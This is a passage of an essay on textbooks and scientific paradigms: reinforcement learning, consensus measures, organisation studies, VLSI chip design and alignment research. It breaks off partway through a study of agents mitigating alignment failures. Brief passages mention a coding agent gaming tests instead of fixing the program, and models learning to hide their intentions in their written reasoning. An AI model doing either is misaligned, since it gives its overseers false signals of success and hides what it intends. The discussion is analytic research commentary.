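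Bertsekas later moved towards his rivals' vocabulary. In *Exact Dynamic Programming* (2019), a chapter from one of his later books, he wrote that "reinforcement learning" and "neuro-dynamic programming" were essentially two names for the same methods. According to MIT's *Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control*, his current course textbook is free to download, includes solved exercises and plays down proofs, though it still builds everything on dynamic programming. Samuelson's rivals copied his design in much the same way. But Bertsekas had shared Sutton and Barto's mathematics from the start, so he can have taken only the name and the teaching style from them.

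If engineers had written the standard textbook, students would probably have learned mostly the same equations. They might have thought less about animals and agents, and more about proofs and systems whose behaviour they already knew. Van Roy acknowledges in *Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, an overview for control theorists, that many of the ideas came from artificial intelligence and that descriptions of animal behaviour partly inspired them. Sutton and Barto acknowledge that their choice of material reflects their long-standing interest in methods that need little computation and no model of the environment.

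### What 75,000 citations can show

Sutton and Barto started a second edition in 2012 and published it in 2018. It is about twice as long as the first, with new chapters on psychology and neuroscience and a section on AlphaGo, the Go program that beat leading human players. Readers can download it free. On an archived copy of the book's web page, Sutton and Barto also offer code and slides, and promise to send the official solutions for a chapter to anyone who sends in their own.

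In March 2025 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gave Sutton and Barto the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. ACM (2025) called their textbook the standard reference in the field, said it had more than 75,000 citations, and credited it with allowing thousands of researchers to understand and contribute to the subject.

The citation count shows that researchers use the book widely, but not that the book made the field grow. A growing field produces more papers, and researchers need something to cite when they define a Markov decision process, even though some will have learned the definition elsewhere. ACM attributes the major practical advances of the previous fifteen years to merging reinforcement learning with deep learning, which uses large neural networks. Most of those years came before the second edition. Researchers could learn reinforcement learning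 from the 1998 edition, but faster computers and better neural networks would have drawn people to the field without the book.

The book's influence is also hard to separate from that of personal teaching, as it was with Feynman's diagrams. Sutton has supervised more than a dozen doctoral students, including David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo. Silver's use of the book's ideas is weak evidence of what a reader Sutton had never taught would have learned from it.

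Notation would be a better guide to the book's influence. Writers on Markov decision processes usually give the probability of the next state and the expected reward separately. In the second edition, Sutton and Barto combine them in one expression, p(s′, r | s, a), the probability of a new state and a reward given the old state and the action. They call this "slightly unusual" and say that their students found it easier. The book's web page supplies a file that others can use to write papers in the same notation. A historian could compare how often the expression appears in papers by people who took a course based on the second edition and in papers by people trained on Bertsekas's books. If it appeared mainly in the first group's papers, that would show that the book had changed how they write, but not whether it had changed what they believe.

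### The reward hypothesis

Researchers who define their field by one problem have to assume that their goals fit it. Sutton and Barto state this assumption as the *reward hypothesis*, the claim that all goals and purposes can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. They credit it to the computer scientist Michael Littman, but most other writers credit Sutton.

Sutton and Barto defend using reward to define goals mainly by pointing to how well it has worked. Researchers have taught robots to walk by rewarding forward motion, and to escape mazes quickly by giving them a reward of −1 for every step. They also warn that the reward must reflect what the designer wants. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game.

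Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, asked exactly what must be true of a goal for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. A reward captures the goal if it ranks policies in the same order as the preferences do. They proved that a suitable reward exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

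1. Completeness. For any two options, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity. If she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
3. Independence. If she prefers A to B, she also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, when the alternative is the same in both gambles.
4. Continuity. If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
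5. Temporal γ-indifference. If the same first step comes before two histories, the gap between them shrinks by a factor that depends only on that step, or stays the same.

Economists have long used the first four axioms, which come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Alone, they guarantee a reward that may depend on everything that has happened so far. The fifth allows the reward to depend on the latest step alone, as a Markov decision process requires. For example, if two histories are worth 10 and 4, adding the same first step to both, with a reward of 1 and a discount of 0.9, makes them worth 10 and 4.6. This shrinks the gap from 6 to 5.4 but cannot reverse the order.

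Some ordinary goals do reverse it. Suppose a robot should clean a different room on Tuesday from the one it cleaned on Monday. The office is a better choice than the kitchen if the robot cleaned the kitchen on Monday, and a worse one if it cleaned the office. No reward that depends only on the room being cleaned can express this. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), by David Abel and colleagues, had already shown that such tasks exist, and gave an efficient method for checking whether a given task is one of them. A simple remedy is to include Monday's room in Tuesday's state.

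Limits on risk are harder to handle. Suppose a delivery robot should make as many deliveries as it can while averaging no more than one collision a day. Plan A makes 6 deliveries a day with 1 collision, and Plan B makes 10 with 2. Plan B breaks the limit, so the owner prefers A. Now suppose the robot will stay parked on half of all days, chosen at random. Plan A then averages 3 deliveries and half a collision, while Plan B averages 5 deliveries and 1 collision. Both are within the limit, so the owner now prefers B, and this reversal violates independence.

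The owner cannot express both preferences in one reward by penalising collisions. If the penalty for each collision is larger than the reward for four deliveries, Plan A scores higher in both cases, and if it is smaller, Plan B does. A better memory won't help the robot either, because the limit applies to an average over possible days, not to any single day. In practice, an engineer can often find a penalty that produces acceptable behaviour in one building but may need a different one in the next.

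Bowling and colleagues say they have neither confirmed nor refuted the hypothesis. They have also released a version of the theorem for the proof checker Lean, so little in the mathematics is left to dispute. People can still disagree about whether goals ought to meet the conditions. A defender of the hypothesis may say that the owner's preferences are confused and that she should decide what a collision is worth, and the owner may answer that she meant to set a limit.

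### Are these dogmas?

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, begin with Kuhn and argue that their field could become the paradigm for a science of intelligent agents if it gave up some habits. The first habit is to study environments more than agents. The field has a standard model of an environment, the Markov decision process, but none of an agent. The second is to treat learning as a search for a solution, after which the agent can stop. Abel and colleagues also want to study agents that keep adapting. They call the reward hypothesis the third dogma, though they concede that it hardly deserves the name, since its supporters have always called it a hypothesis.

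"Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning" calls the treatment of learning as finding a solution the second dogma. Its reply draws partly on Sutton and Barto, who wrote that an agent is always trying to increase its reward and need not ever reach the maximum. The second edition of their textbook also covers tasks that never end and problems that change while the agent is learning, so the book is an unlikely source of the dogma. More likely sources are the theorem that every finite Markov decision process has an optimal policy, which gives researchers a definite goal, and tests such as board games that an agent can master.

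Abel and colleagues do not discuss at length one defence of the first dogma. The textbook leaves the inside of the agent almost entirely open, so researchers have been able to build agents from tables, small neural networks and very large ones. A standard model of an agent adopted in 1998 might have excluded some of these. But without one, it is hard to state general results about agents, such as how limited memory affects them, or even to say what separates two familiar families of agent.

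On the third, Abel and colleagues concentrate on completeness. A person may have no common measure for justice and happiness, or for a walk on the beach and breakfast. Being forced to choose between two things is different from being indifferent between them, though a designer could reply that her machine has to do something and that whatever it does amounts to a ranking. If you add a small coin to the walk, someone who was indifferent will take the walk, but someone who can't compare it with breakfast may be no closer to a decision.

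The critics are insiders. Abel worked on all three papers, and Bowling works at the same Alberta institute as Sutton. This fits Kuhn's view that people trained in a paradigm are well placed to find its limits. The criticism has also begun to reach teaching material. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a long survey with nearly the same title as the textbook, says that the truth of the reward hypothesis depends on what readers mean by goals and purposes. Sutton and Barto have also changed their minds about part of the formalism. In a section of the second edition called "Deprecating the Discounted Setting", they argue for average reward instead of discounted reward in some tasks that never end.

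### Training language models

Chatbots are now the most widely used products of reinforcement learning, but neither edition of the textbook discusses them. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. According to ACM, OpenAI then trained ChatGPT with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*.

In this method, people compare pairs of answers to the same question. The developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to give each answer a score r that predicts their choices. In the usual version, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

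1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2.1 and B scores 1.0, the model predicts that about 75% of people will prefer A. The developers then have the language model write new answers and adjust it to get higher scores. They subtract a penalty when the language model drifts too far from the original, because the reward model only imitates human judgement and becomes unreliable on strange text. With a penalty weight of 0.1, an answer that scores 2.1 but has become 20 times as likely as before ends up with 2.1 − 0.1 × ln 20, or about 1.8.

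Many developers also train a *critic*, a value function in the textbook's sense, which estimates the final score from an unfinished answer. If its estimate rises from 1.2 to 1.5 after one more word, the temporal-difference error is 0.3, and training makes that word more likely. So the original form of the method kept many of the textbook's ideas.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a simpler method that many others then took up. Its model DeepSeek-R1 practised on problems with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding, so the developers needed no model of human preferences for those problems. They also dropped the critic. The model writes several answers to one problem, and training compares each with the average for the group. If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25. The correct answers are 0.75 above it and become more likely,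 while the wrong ones are 0.25 below it and become less likely. (DeepSeek also divided these differences by their spread.)

| Part of the textbook | Human feedback, with a critic | Checkable problems, with group averages |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The language model | The language model |
| Reward | A learned imitation of people's choices | The result of an automatic check |
| Value function and temporal-difference error | Kept | Dropped |
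| Discounting | Usually dropped | Usually dropped |
| An environment that responds | Dropped, since the next state is just the text so far plus one word | Dropped for single answers, kept for agents |
| Learning during ordinary use | Dropped | Dropped |

Sutton and Barto wrote that if one had to choose a single idea as "central and novel" to reinforcement learning, it would be temporal-difference learning. DeepSeek's method does not use it and instead compares a reward with an average. The textbook's first edition includes a method that does much the same thing, called reinforcement comparison, but in the chapter on slot machines, the simplest problems in the book. Developers seem to have chosen whatever methods from the book worked on large models without much computation. They followed its vocabulary more closely than its ranking of ideas, which counts against the view that a standard textbook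 determines which methods its readers will use.

Some of the dropped material has become relevant again. In 2025 and 2026 developers increasingly trained language models as agents that run a program, read the error message and try again, perhaps hundreds of times before anyone checks the result. The next state now depends on how a computer or website responds, much as the can-collecting robot's next state depends on its office. It is also hard to decide which of many earlier steps deserve credit for a success, a problem the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky described in 1961. Some teams train critics to do this. Sutton and Barto's warning about captured chess pieces also applies, since a coding agent rewarded for passing tests may learn to satisfy the tests without fixing the program.

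Sutton doubts that language models belong to the tradition he helped found. He argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a model has no goal in ordinary conversation and gets no feedback about what it should have said, whereas reinforcement learning defines the right action as the one that brings reward. Training on checkable problems partly answers this objection, because a correct proof earns a reward. But the rewards stop when training ends. A user who gets a bad answer usually asks again, and the model has learned nothing lasting from its first attempt.

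## Measuring agreement in a field and trying to create it

Sutton and Barto set out to make reinforcement learning a field. To find out how far a textbook like theirs succeeded, a historian would have to measure how much researchers agreed before and after it came out. Sociologists have been devising measures of agreement since about 1970, though they have mostly used them to compare disciplines.

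### Surveys and indirect measures

In 1972 Lodahl and Gordon published a survey of professors and department heads in physics, chemistry, sociology and political science. Respondents ranked those four fields, plus biology, economics and psychology, by how much each field's members agreed on laws, theory and methods. According to Pfeffer (1993), in *Barriers to the Advance of Organizational Science*, the respondents gave much the same rankings. Evans, Gomez and McFarland (2016), in *Measuring Paradigmaticness of Disciplines Using Text*, add that physicists and sociologists both put physics and chemistry at the top and sociology and political science at the bottom.

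Such a ranking may only reflect reputations, since a chemist who has never read any political science can still put it last. Lodahl and Gordon's questions about teaching are more useful, because people who teach a course are well placed to know whether their colleagues would teach it the same way. Social scientists reported less agreement than physical scientists about what courses should contain, including broad survey courses, and about what a graduate degree should require. This result supports Kuhn's remark that textbooks competing for the same science course differ mainly in level and teaching detail.

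Other researchers looked for signs of agreement that don't depend on anyone's opinion. People who share a vocabulary don't have to define their terms, so their dissertations should be shorter. A department can require a long sequence of courses only if its teachers agree on what each course covers, so long chains of prerequisites also suggest agreement. A scale built from such signs correlated above 0.8 with Lodahl and Gordon's ranking. But it covered only seven fields, and physics dissertations may be short only because equations take up less room than interviews.

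The historian Derek de Solla Price suggested counting how many of a field's references are less than five years old, reasoning that researchers in a settled field build quickly on recent results. Later work showed that his results came from differences in how fast fields grow. If a field's output grows by 10% a year, about 38% of its papers are less than five years old, so about 38% of its references would be recent even if authors cited earlier papers at random. With 2% growth, the figure would be only 9%.

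### The textbook core and the research frontier

The sociologist Stephen Cole spent seven years comparing the natural and social sciences and brought the results together in *The Hierarchy of the sciences* (1983). He separated a field's *core*, the few theories that nearly everyone considers important, from its *research frontier*, the new work that others have yet to judge. Undergraduates learn the core from textbooks and see little of the frontier.

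Evans and colleagues report that Cole found agreement in the core. At the frontier, he compared how scientists evaluated one another's new research and whom they cited, among other measures, and found few differences between the disciplines at the top of the usual ranking and those at the bottom. Physicists seemed to disagree about new work roughly as much as sociologists did. A physics student could easily miss this because the textbook leaves out the work that physicists are still arguing about.

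Cole did find that textbooks in the softer sciences relied on more recent work, according to Wikipedia's *Hard and soft science*. Price had treated recent references as a sign of a hard science, but he was counting them in research papers. Both ideas fit Kuhn's account, in which beginners study old achievements while researchers read the latest articles. But sociology textbooks may also cite newer work because society changes. Students may learn little about marriage today from a 1950s study, even if it was sound, whereas pendulums still swing as they did when Huygens studied them.

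Journal rejection rates are the best evidence against Cole's view of the frontier. Pfeffer cites Lowell Hargens's study of 30 journals, in which those in the physical and biological sciences typically accepted 60% or more of submissions, while those in sociology, psychology, anthropology and political science accepted 20% or less. Hargens showed that lack of space did not explain the gap, since rejection rates hardly changed when the number of submissions did. But the gap may come from different editorial habits. If physics journals publish anything without an obvious mistake and let readers decide whether it matters, they will accept most papers however much physicists disagree about them.

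Evans and colleagues tried to measure core and frontier from the words that researchers use. They took a random 5% of the articles that a large database listed under eight disciplines between 1991 and 2011, which gave them 167,959 titles and abstracts. They reasoned that competing schools each have their own terms, so a divided field will spread its language over many words, while a few words will dominate in a field with a shared paradigm. Their measure of consensus is

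consensus = 1 − H / log V

Here V is the number of different words, and H is the *entropy*, −Σ p log p, where p is each word's share of the text. If a discipline used only four words, each a quarter of the time, H would equal log 4 and consensus would be 0. If one word made up 70% of the text and the others 10% each, consensus would be 0.32.

They also split the articles into three-year periods and compared each period with the next. For the frontier, they measured how many words disappeared or were new, counting rare words as heavily as common ones. For the core, they compared how often each word occurred, so that common words mattered most.

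On average, the natural sciences scored higher on all three measures. Physics had the most stable core and political science the least stable. The frontier results were more mixed. Chemistry and biology changed their vocabulary faster than physics did, and sociology and political science changed theirs faster than economics and psychology did. These results don't contradict Cole, who asked whether researchers agree about new work, because researchers can drop a topic quickly without ever having agreed about it.

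Part of the difference in consensus may come from sample size. A larger sample contains more words that occur only once or twice, and these raise log V more than they raise H. For 2009 to 2011, the physics sample had about 17 times as many words as the sociology sample. Evans and colleagues got similar results with broader samples, but comparing samples of equal length would be more convincing. Shared words can also hide disagreement. For example, psychologists all wrote "p < .05" but meant different things by it.

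### How many terms do psychology textbooks share?

Introductory psychology textbooks have similar tables of contents. *Cover Story*, published by the Association for Psychological Science and written by a textbook author whose own book was nearing its tenth edition, compares such a book to a sonnet, whose form is set by history and instructors' expectations. It reports that chapter titles and their order vary little between books and have changed little over time.

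The books overlap much less in their individual terms. Oregon State University's *Selected Research* lists a 2000 paper by Zechmeister and Zechmeister under this finding, and later studies agree. For *Not Quite on the Same Page* (Slade and Gurung, 2024), two trained readers went through five commonly used textbooks page by page and listed 3,878 key terms. Of these, 2,766 (71%) appeared in only one book and 154 (4%) appeared in all five.

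The books would seem less different to a student than these percentages suggest. The average book contained about 1,220 of the terms, of which roughly 45% were in none of the other four books and 13% were in all of them. A student who changed textbooks mid-year would still meet many unfamiliar terms.

*Frequently Cited Concepts in Current Introduction to Psychology Textbooks* (Proctor and Williams, 2006) used a larger sample, the glossaries of 33 textbooks. Merging synonyms left 4,902 concepts, of which 428 were in at least half the glossaries and only 33 were in every one. But glossaries are an imperfect guide to what a book teaches. Nine of them had no entry for "memory" and eleven had none for "language", though the textbooks almost certainly covered both subjects.

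Ten of the 33 universal concepts come from research on conditioning, such as Pavlov's experiments with dogs, and several are parts of the nervous system. The list also includes Freud's id, ego and superego, which many psychologists teach without accepting his theory. An author may define a term because every student is expected to know it, so a shared vocabulary is weak evidence of shared beliefs. These studies also didn't count terms in physics or chemistry textbooks, so they can't show whether psychologists share less than other scientists do.

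Some of the researchers hoped their counts would help create a core as well as measure one. Griggs, Bujak-Johnson and Proctor (2004), in *Using Common Core Vocabulary in Text Selection and Teaching the Introductory Course*, found 155 terms that appeared in at least 80% of textbooks and suggested that teachers build their courses around lists like this. If enough teachers did, the most common terms would become even more common, whether or not they were the most important. This does not seem to have happened yet, since *What's Hot in Psychology Today* (2025) reports that teachers still have no universally agreed list of key terms.

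### Pfeffer's case for a paradigm

Jeffrey Pfeffer, a professor at Stanford, wanted agreement on a much larger scale. His field, organisation studies, examines how companies, hospitals, government offices and other organisations work, and it borrows theories from sociology, psychology and economics. In 1992 he told his colleagues at the Academy of Management, an American association of management scholars, that this openness was becoming dangerous. He published the argument the next year. It runs roughly as follows:

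1. Some fields agree much more than others, and organisation studies agrees very little. When one study asked 105 researchers what most needed investigating, they made 146 suggestions, and 106 of those came from only one person.
2. Agreement brings money and power. Physical scientists received more funding than social scientists, even after allowing for the size and quality of their departments. Colleagues who agree can also act together when a university divides its budget.
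3. Agreement directs rewards to good work. In fields with less of it, grants from the National Science Foundation depended more on whether the applicant's university had someone on the advisory board. Researchers in such fields have more reason to spend their time on academic politics.
4. Knowledge accumulates only if researchers agree on enough to build on one another's results.
5. The subject matter does not fix how much a field agrees. Economists and sociologists both study people, but economists agree more. Political science came last in Lodahl and Gordon's survey, then became one of the more unified social sciences by adopting methods and assumptions from economics.
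6. Where there is agreement, a small elite has created and enforced it by controlling journals, jobs and professional associations. The Academy of Management did the opposite. It chose officers and editors to represent every region, type of college and theoretical outlook, and it gave awards for new concepts but not for testing old ones.

Pfeffer concluded that researchers in his field had to commit to some fundamental questions and to rules for settling disputes. Otherwise they would lose the contest for resources, and a more unified discipline such as economics might take over their subject.

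He did not say which theory should win, and he accepted that people could pursue the same questions in many ways. He also acknowledged that members of unified fields criticise people who leave the established path "regardless of their power or the validity of their ideas". His example was Robert Reich, a lawyer whom Bill Clinton chose in 1992 to lead his economics transition team. Economists objected, mostly because Reich had no doctorate in economics.

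The argument is weakest where it moves from correlation to advice. Governments may pay for physics because it leads to useful inventions, and physicists may agree because their theories work. In that case, an elite that imposed agreement on organisation studies would not attract more funding for the field. Pfeffer's best reply is a study with William Moore that followed departments' budgets on two university campuses over time, and so allowed for their different starting points. But another study by the pair found that a department's level of agreement had no significant effect on how fast its professors' pay rose.

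Pfeffer also relied on Cole for the claim that knowledge needs consensus, although Cole's research makes it less clear what kind. If physicists make progress while disagreeing about new work as much as sociologists do, agreement on the core may be enough. A field might get that agreement from its textbooks while its journals stay as varied as before. Pfeffer presented his account of how elites had unified economics and political science as his impression, and said that somebody ought to study the history.

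### Van Maanen's reply

The Academy's organisation theorists invited John Van Maanen to give the next year's lecture, and he used it to answer Pfeffer. In the published version, *Crossroads Style as Theory* (1995), he describes himself as a kind of volunteer firefighter putting out a fire that Pfeffer had started. According to AcaWiki's *Style as theory*, he read Pfeffer as calling for the field to be purged of less scientific work, which would have included Van Maanen's own.

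Van Maanen thought that organisation theorists already imitated scientists too much, and that this had made their writing bland. His main example was Karl Weick, one of the field's most admired thinkers. Weick wrote rambling essays full of allegory and paradox, and often left his terms undefined so that readers would pick up their meaning from repeated use. Van Maanen argued that much of the work's value came from this style. Editors enforcing a single method might have turned it down.

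Van Maanen also argued that theories of organisations help to create the organisations they describe. If business schools teach that employees work only for money, managers who believe it may pay for every task separately and watch everyone closely, and their employees may stop doing anything they aren't paid for. The theory then looks correct, partly because people were taught it. He concluded that theorising was too important to leave to "a small set of self-proclaimed experts".

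This objection is better than the one about style, because if teaching a theory can make it look true, an elite could impose a bad theory and never find out. The example of one brilliant essayist does not show that a whole field of essayists would learn much from each other. Van Maanen's case is weaker on money, since a department that loses its budget can't support scholars who admire Weick either.

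In *Mortality, Reproducibility, and the Persistence of Styles of Theory* (1995), Pfeffer accused Van Maanen of attacking a caricature of normal science with emotional adjectives such as "shrill" and "insufferably smug". The exchange did not unite the field. More than ten years later, *Making a life in the field of organization science* (2007) observed that "many flowers are still blooming", so nobody had tried Pfeffer's remedy widely enough to show whether it worked.

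### A textbook for chip designers

Lynn Conway and Carver Mead changed how people in their field worked, and a textbook was central to their plan. Most of what follows comes from Conway's *Reminiscences of the VLSI Revolution* (2012), so it relies on the memory of someone whose effort succeeded.

In the mid-1970s engineers could see that a single chip would eventually hold millions of transistors, a scale they called *very-large-scale integration*, or VLSI, but nobody had a good method for designing such a complicated chip. One group of specialists planned the computer, another worked out its logic, and others designed the circuits and drew the layout, each passing its work to the next. Almost nobody outside the chip companies could get a design manufactured. Conway was a computer architect at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), and Mead taught device physics and circuit design at Caltech.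 They wanted people who understood how a whole computer worked to be able to design a chip from start to finish.

The layout was hardest to simplify. Wires on a chip run in several layers, and manufacturers had rules about how narrow the wires could be and how close together. The rules often filled 40 pages or more and differed for every manufacturing process. In 1977 Conway replaced the lengths with ratios. She found the largest of the minimum widths and gaps that a process required, defined λ as half of that, and stated each rule as a multiple of λ. Wires in the metal layer, for example, had to be at least 3λ wide and 3λ apart. The full set of rules fit on two pages.

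A designer could then use the same drawing for a better process just by changing λ. In 1978 Conway's group had chips made with λ at 3 micrometres, so a metal wire was 9 micrometres wide. A year later λ was 2.5, and the same wire would have been 7.5 micrometres wide without anyone redrawing it.

The simple rules wasted space that professional layout designers worked hard to save with odd angles and curves. Conway answered that the number of transistors that fit on a chip was doubling about every two years. At that rate, shrinking a layout's area by 20% is equivalent to about eight months of ordinary progress, so a designer who needs a year to do it would be better off waiting for the next process. She adds that designs made by the new method were often far smaller anyway, because the architect could rearrange the whole system.

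### Drafts, courses and students' chips

Conway doubted that journal articles would persuade anyone to abandon so much established practice, so in June 1977 she proposed a book. She reasoned that if it was comprehensive and full of good examples, it would "appear to reflect years of mature practice" and people would take it seriously. Kuhn thought that scientists write textbooks once they agree, but Conway deliberately wrote hers to suggest agreement that didn't yet exist. Although she was the main author, she and Mead put his name first because he was a well-known professor.

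Teachers tried out the drafts while Conway was still writing. Mead at Caltech and Carlo Séquin at Berkeley used three chapters in autumn 1977, and two more universities used five chapters the following spring. In autumn 1978 Conway taught a full course at MIT to 32 students and nine staff members. She covered the method in the first half of the semester so that students could spend the second half designing their own chips.

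On 6 December 1978 she sent the students' designs to PARC over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Her colleagues combined 19 projects into one chip design, had it manufactured, and sent the packaged chips back to MIT six weeks later. One student's memory system worked completely. Guy Steele attempted an entire microprocessor for the programming language LISP, and it failed only because of three small wiring errors.

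Specialists in each stage of chip design still thought that the part of the method they knew best was far too crude to work. Researchers in another PARC laboratory dismissed the projects as toys and asked why Xerox was paying for them. When Conway offered to make chips for every university teaching the course in autumn 1979, even Mead told her not to, because he worried that the defence research agency DARPA would take the credit and wanted each university to deal with manufacturers directly. A senior academic visited PARC's director to warn him that Conway was "crazy" and that Xerox would be embarrassed, but the director let her go ahead.

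Twelve universities took part, using the newly printed *Introduction to VLSI Systems* (1980). Designs were due on 4 December. Conway's group merged 82 projects by 124 designers onto shared wafers and shipped the packaged chips 29 days later, at a price comparable to building the same prototypes from standard parts. One of the projects was an early version of the graphics processor on which Jim Clark founded Silicon Graphics.

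The next round, in the spring of 1980, included 171 projects. DARPA then paid for a permanent version of the service at the University of Southern California and put tens of millions of dollars into VLSI research. Conway reports that 120 universities were teaching the course within two years. She thinks most of the 1979 students didn't know they were part of a revolution and assumed that everyone in Silicon Valley designed chips this way, although the method was disputed.

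The book had a lot of help. Conway says that her lecture notes, printed as a guide for instructors, were the first full explanation of the method. Her group also trained teachers in short courses and on videotape, which fits Kaiser's finding that physicists learned Feynman's diagrams mainly from one another. A student who wanted a chip had to submit the design in the file format that her group accepted. Still, the λ rules were one person's invention, and universities adopted them before experts agreed that they were any good. The textbook and its course therefore did far more than record a consensus.

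### Why chips could settle the argument

Conway could answer her critics with a working chip. If the rules had been as crude as the specialists feared, within weeks many of the chips would have come back not working. The chips also helped distinguish a student's mistakes from faults in the method. Steele could trace his project's failure to three wires, and other projects built by the same rules worked.

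Working chips did not prove that the method was the best available, because another set of simple rules might have done as well. Prototypes also don't compete on price with mass-produced chips, where wasted space costs money. But engineers already agreed that a chip should work, so Conway only had to persuade them to change how they designed it. Pfeffer's colleagues disagreed about which questions mattered and even about how to settle their disagreements.

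Pfeffer's proposal had no equivalent test. If the leading journals had enforced one theory of organisations from 1993, its supporters might have had larger budgets, longer chains of courses and fewer rejected papers ten years later. By Pfeffer's own account, agreement alone brings these benefits, so the field could have had them all even if the theory were wrong.

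## Whether alignment has settled problems and methods to teach

Conway's students could find out within weeks whether their chips worked. Alignment researchers have nearly as good tests for some problems. For example, they can train a chatbot to stop agreeing with its users' mistakes and then measure how often it still does. For other problems, such as how to supervise an AI system more capable than its supervisors, they have no accepted test. Anyone writing an alignment textbook therefore has to work out which parts of the field are settled enough to teach, and the common description of the whole field as pre-paradigmatic doesn't help much.

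### What people mean by "pre-paradigmatic"

Researchers who describe alignment this way are often complaining that they can't tell how new work fits with the rest. In complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require, most papers offer one of a few familiar kinds of result, such as a faster algorithm, so a trained reader can judge a paper without knowing who wrote it. Alignment researchers often look at the author's name first, because they need to know which school the work comes from to tell what a word like "agent" means in it.

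Others use "pre-paradigmatic" to mean less than Kuhn did. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (Sharkey, 2025) denies that the word applies to mechanistic interpretability, one part of the field. In response, one commenter guessed that many people who use the word only mean that the field has no good paradigm yet, and another asked what else to call such a field. In Kuhn's later account, each rival school in an unsettled field has its own paradigm, so he would have expected such a field to have several unsatisfactory paradigms.

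On a stricter reading of Kuhn, a paradigm wins by solving problems that rival groups already consider urgent, as Franklin's theory did with the Leyden jar. If so, alignment researchers who want to create a paradigm should find out which problems the other schools care about and solve one of them by their own methods. Explaining their outlooks to one another until they reach a compromise won't create one. Franklin's rivals did not need to share his outlook to see that he had explained the jar, though some researchers think a newcomer to an unsettled field still has to do a lot of explaining, since nobody can build on an approach they don't understand.

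The advice works only if the schools share an urgent problem. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, describe three aims called alignment. Many developers want AI systems to reliably do what people ask. Researchers concerned with social harm want systems that don't spread misinformation or entrench discrimination. People who fear an AI takeover want to keep future systems from pursuing harmful goals of their own. The phrase "AI alignment" first appeared in this third group's work, in about 2016.

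Progress towards one aim can set back another. A model that makes fewer false statements is more useful and spreads less misinformation, but it is more capable, and people who fear an AI takeover may not want that without extra safeguards. Developers can also train a model to keep anything objectionable out of its written reasoning. Users may like the result, but the model may have learned to hide its intentions.

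Jha and colleagues conclude that no single ideal of alignment can cover all three aims, but this doesn't follow. A higher dose of a drug may be more effective and less safe, yet doctors can still say what a good drug would be. However, people who weigh the aims differently may not accept, or even hear of, one another's successes. Jha and colleagues cite a 2025 study which found that researchers in AI ethics and AI safety mostly cite their own side. They also grant that some projects, such as filtering harmful material out of training data, serve several aims at once. If any problem can unite alignment researchers, as the Leyden jar helped unite researchers studying electricity, it is probably one of this kind.

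### Should researchers look for one paradigm?

Some researchers think alignment must become a normal science before anyone can solve it. They reason that people make faster progress when they can build on one another's results without reopening the foundations, and that AI is improving too quickly for slow progress to be enough. They also follow Kuhn in thinking that facts collected without a paradigm will support almost any conclusion. The forum post *mech interp lacks good paradigms* illustrates this with a microprocessor. Engineers understand the chip completely, but someone who only disabled parts of it to see what stopped working would learn very little about how it computes. More experiments of the same kind wouldn't help, because the experimenter would still lack the right concepts.

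Their opponents also value normal science but think it is too early to choose one paradigm for the whole field. The field could choose one by having everyone study a basic concept, most plausibly agency, in the hope that fully understanding it would make the solution obvious. But a science's first paradigm often turns out to be badly suited to the questions later scientists consider fundamental, and replacing it can take decades. Alternatively, the field could define the problem first, by deciding what kind of AI is at issue and what counts as good behaviour, and then work only on solutions. Researchers would make steady progress, but possibly on the wrong problem. The opponents would rather let several paradigms coexist and ask authors to state which kind of AI and good behaviour they mean.

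Other researchers reply that hardly anyone wants to impose a single paradigm, and that people who call the field confusing aren't demanding a quick end to the confusion. They add that the field would already be somewhat paradigmatic if all its members stated their assumptions in this way.

Both sides appeal to the shortage of time. If there is time for only one paradigm, choosing a bad one would do great harm, but so would never choosing. The two sides have less to disagree about if a group can do normal science without the whole field agreeing. Twenty people who share a method can build on one another's results while twenty others try something else. Programmers have long worked like this, some preferring loops and others recursion for the same job. Kuhn's electricians did too, though they disagreed about whether there were one or two electric fluids.

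*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that researchers share standards of evidence even where they don't share a theory. It takes the values Kuhn thought scientists use to choose between theories (accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness) and adds a margin of safety in the worst case. It warns that the high stakes could otherwise "reward premature consensus". Such standards would be useful, but researchers would still have to decide how to weigh them. A training method that works 999 times in 1,000 does well on accuracy but may do badly on worst-case safety, and developers are likely to judge it differently from people who fear an AI takeover.

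### Ten failures that researchers can measure

Training from human feedback comes closest to meeting Kuhn's two conditions, that an achievement draw people away from rival ways of working and leave them problems to solve. Chatbot developers adopted it widely, and Meta trained Llama 2-Chat with more than 1.4 million human comparisons of answers. Many problems remain, because models trained this way still flatter users, invent facts and can be manipulated with *jailbreaks*, which are tricks for getting harmful answers out of them. Researchers have built public benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, for many of these failures.

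Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked whether AI agents could reduce ten well-characterized alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read a survey of earlier research and proposed ways to train a small open model. They had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor to carry out each proposal. They shared their results and continued for up to 48 hours. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the benchmarks, and a separate program scored the results.

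The score for each benchmark is the share of the distance to perfection that the training covers:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

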